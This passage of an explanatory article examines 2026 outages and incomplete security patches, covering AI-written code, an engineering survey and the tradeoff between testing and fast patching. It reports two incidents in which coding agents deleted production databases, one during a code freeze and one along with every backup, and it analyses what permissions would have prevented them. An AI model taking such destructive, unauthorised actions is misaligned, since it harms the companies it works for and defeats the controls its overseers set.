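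A load test on the newest production hardware, with Teams traffic included and some servers removed, could therefore have exposed the fault. Testing each condition separately might have missed it. Even without knowing about the lock, the testers could have used differential testing to compare the speed of the old and new versions. They could have run both side by side, raised the load until one stopped responding, and rejected the fix if the new version failed much earlier.

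Such a test would have been reasonable, because the gateway was supposed to cope with these conditions. Microsoft describes all three, even in combination, as within normal operating parameters. A longer staged release would have helped only if the same conditions had coincided during it. The fix had run for three months without problems, which showed that it worked under the load it had received.

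### Harmful actions by AI agents

It is hard to find a public incident in which an AI-written fix passed a known check and then caused an outage. One reason may be that companies rarely publish who or what wrote a faulty change.

The Financial Times linked outages at Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them. Woodruff, who argues that developers are releasing AI-written code faster than they can review it, accepts that nobody has traced any of the November outages to such code. Amazon's reply does not rule out other kinds of AI involvement, such as an engineer following a tool's bad advice and writing the code by hand.

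There is better evidence of agents doing damage directly, including two cases Woodruff describes. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's production database and every volume backup with a single command, in nine seconds. Woodruff's brief account doesn't establish that either agent was attempting a repair, or that any check had approved the deletion.

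Both cases still show what a precondition for a repair agent would have to cover. A code freeze protects a database only if the agent's account lacks permission to change the database. In the second case, a check that a backup existed would have passed but protected nothing, because the agent's command could also delete the backups. The precondition needed to require a backup somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

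### Security patches that needed another fix

Other patches fail by leaving the vulnerability open, which causes no outage and can go unnoticed for months. Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security searched all published vulnerability records and all GitHub-reviewed advisories for later notices that described an earlier fix as incomplete or possible to bypass. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub that were later reported broken had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*.

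Because this is a share, the growing number of patches can't explain the rise by itself. But it is based on reports, so people may just be finding more of the broken fixes. Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws attackers are known to have used were reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, and he thinks this is probably because more people study them. If researchers and attackers now use AI to study every patch, the reported share would rise even if the patches were no worse than before. The data also don't separate fixes written by people from fixes written by models.

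Fixes that block a list of bad inputs appear especially often. In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube tried to fix a flaw that let an attacker make the mail server fetch pages from private addresses. They blocked links to those addresses but missed domain names that lead to them and other ways of writing them. For example, 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, can also be written as 2130706433. The developers closed these gaps only after three more vulnerabilities were published, in May, July and August.

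A reproduction test containing only the original link would have passed after the first fix. A better test would have checked where the server connected, regardless of how the link was written. The AI patches in the 1Password study often had the same weakness as this first fix. In this case, people who knew the program well needed several attempts to fix the problem.

Large vendors also release incomplete fixes. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 was already using. Researchers at Akamai found a way around the patch. Attackers also exploited this second flaw, which Microsoft fixed in April.

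### What the outage survey can show

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a widely quoted survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US or UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% reported that their company had had a production incident or service outage in the previous six months "linked to its use of AI-coding tools".

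The headline overstates the finding. An incident can be "linked" to a tool even if code the tool wrote didn't cause it, for instance if an engineer relied on a wrong diagnosis. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. The answers are also managers' impressions, and Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging.

Even if every answer is accurate, the 81% reveals little about how risky a single change is. Suppose each company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and one in 600 causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is

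1 − (599/600)^1000 ≈ 81%

If each company made 10,000 changes, a rate of one in 6,000 would give the same result. The survey has no comparable figure for code written without AI, and that figure might also be close to 81% at large companies.

Such incidents are common enough that most of the leaders surveyed had noticed one. If the 300 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, but a sample of companies with critical, complicated software can't represent the industry. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, which suggests that human review often protects less than its place in the process implies.

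Incidents per change would be a more useful measure. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier rate, on teams that used AI heavily. This is a much bigger difference than the odds ratio of 1.62 that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for later fixes in public projects. Part of the rise may come from size, since AI-assisted pull requests are often several times larger and one large request can contain as many mistakes as several small ones.

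### Testing longer or patching sooner

Many security specialists think the outages show that testing has fallen behind. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. The number of fixes has also grown. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier.

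However, outages can increase even if each patch is tested as well as before. If 2% of patches cause a failure, 170 patches lead to three or four failures and 1,400 lead to 28. To keep the number of failures constant, an organisation would have to cut the failure rate per patch by a factor of about eight.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that staff don't always have time to test every update, but he considers some disruption acceptable. He told Forlini that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive, but letting it collapse is obviously worse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

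Whether to delay a fix for more testing depends on the flaw. Suppose three more days of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage costs $1 million. The testing would then save $15,000 on average. If a break-in through the unfixed flaw costs $20 million, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a break-in during those three days is below 0.075%, or about one in 1,300.

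When attackers are already using a flaw against similar organisations, the risk is probably higher than that, and the patch should go out at once. But of the 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted in 2026, only 1,363 were known to have been exploited anywhere. A typical company probably faces very little risk that attackers will use any given one of the others against it within three days, so it has time to test the patch. However, nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will choose, and AI is helping them turn published patches into attacks faster.

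The bridge comparison also leaves out that an outage can weaken security. During Microsoft's outage, the system that removes malicious emails after delivery was delayed because it lacked current threat information. Some users who clicked on a link may have seen an option to skip the safety check, according to Slashdot's account of the final report in *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).
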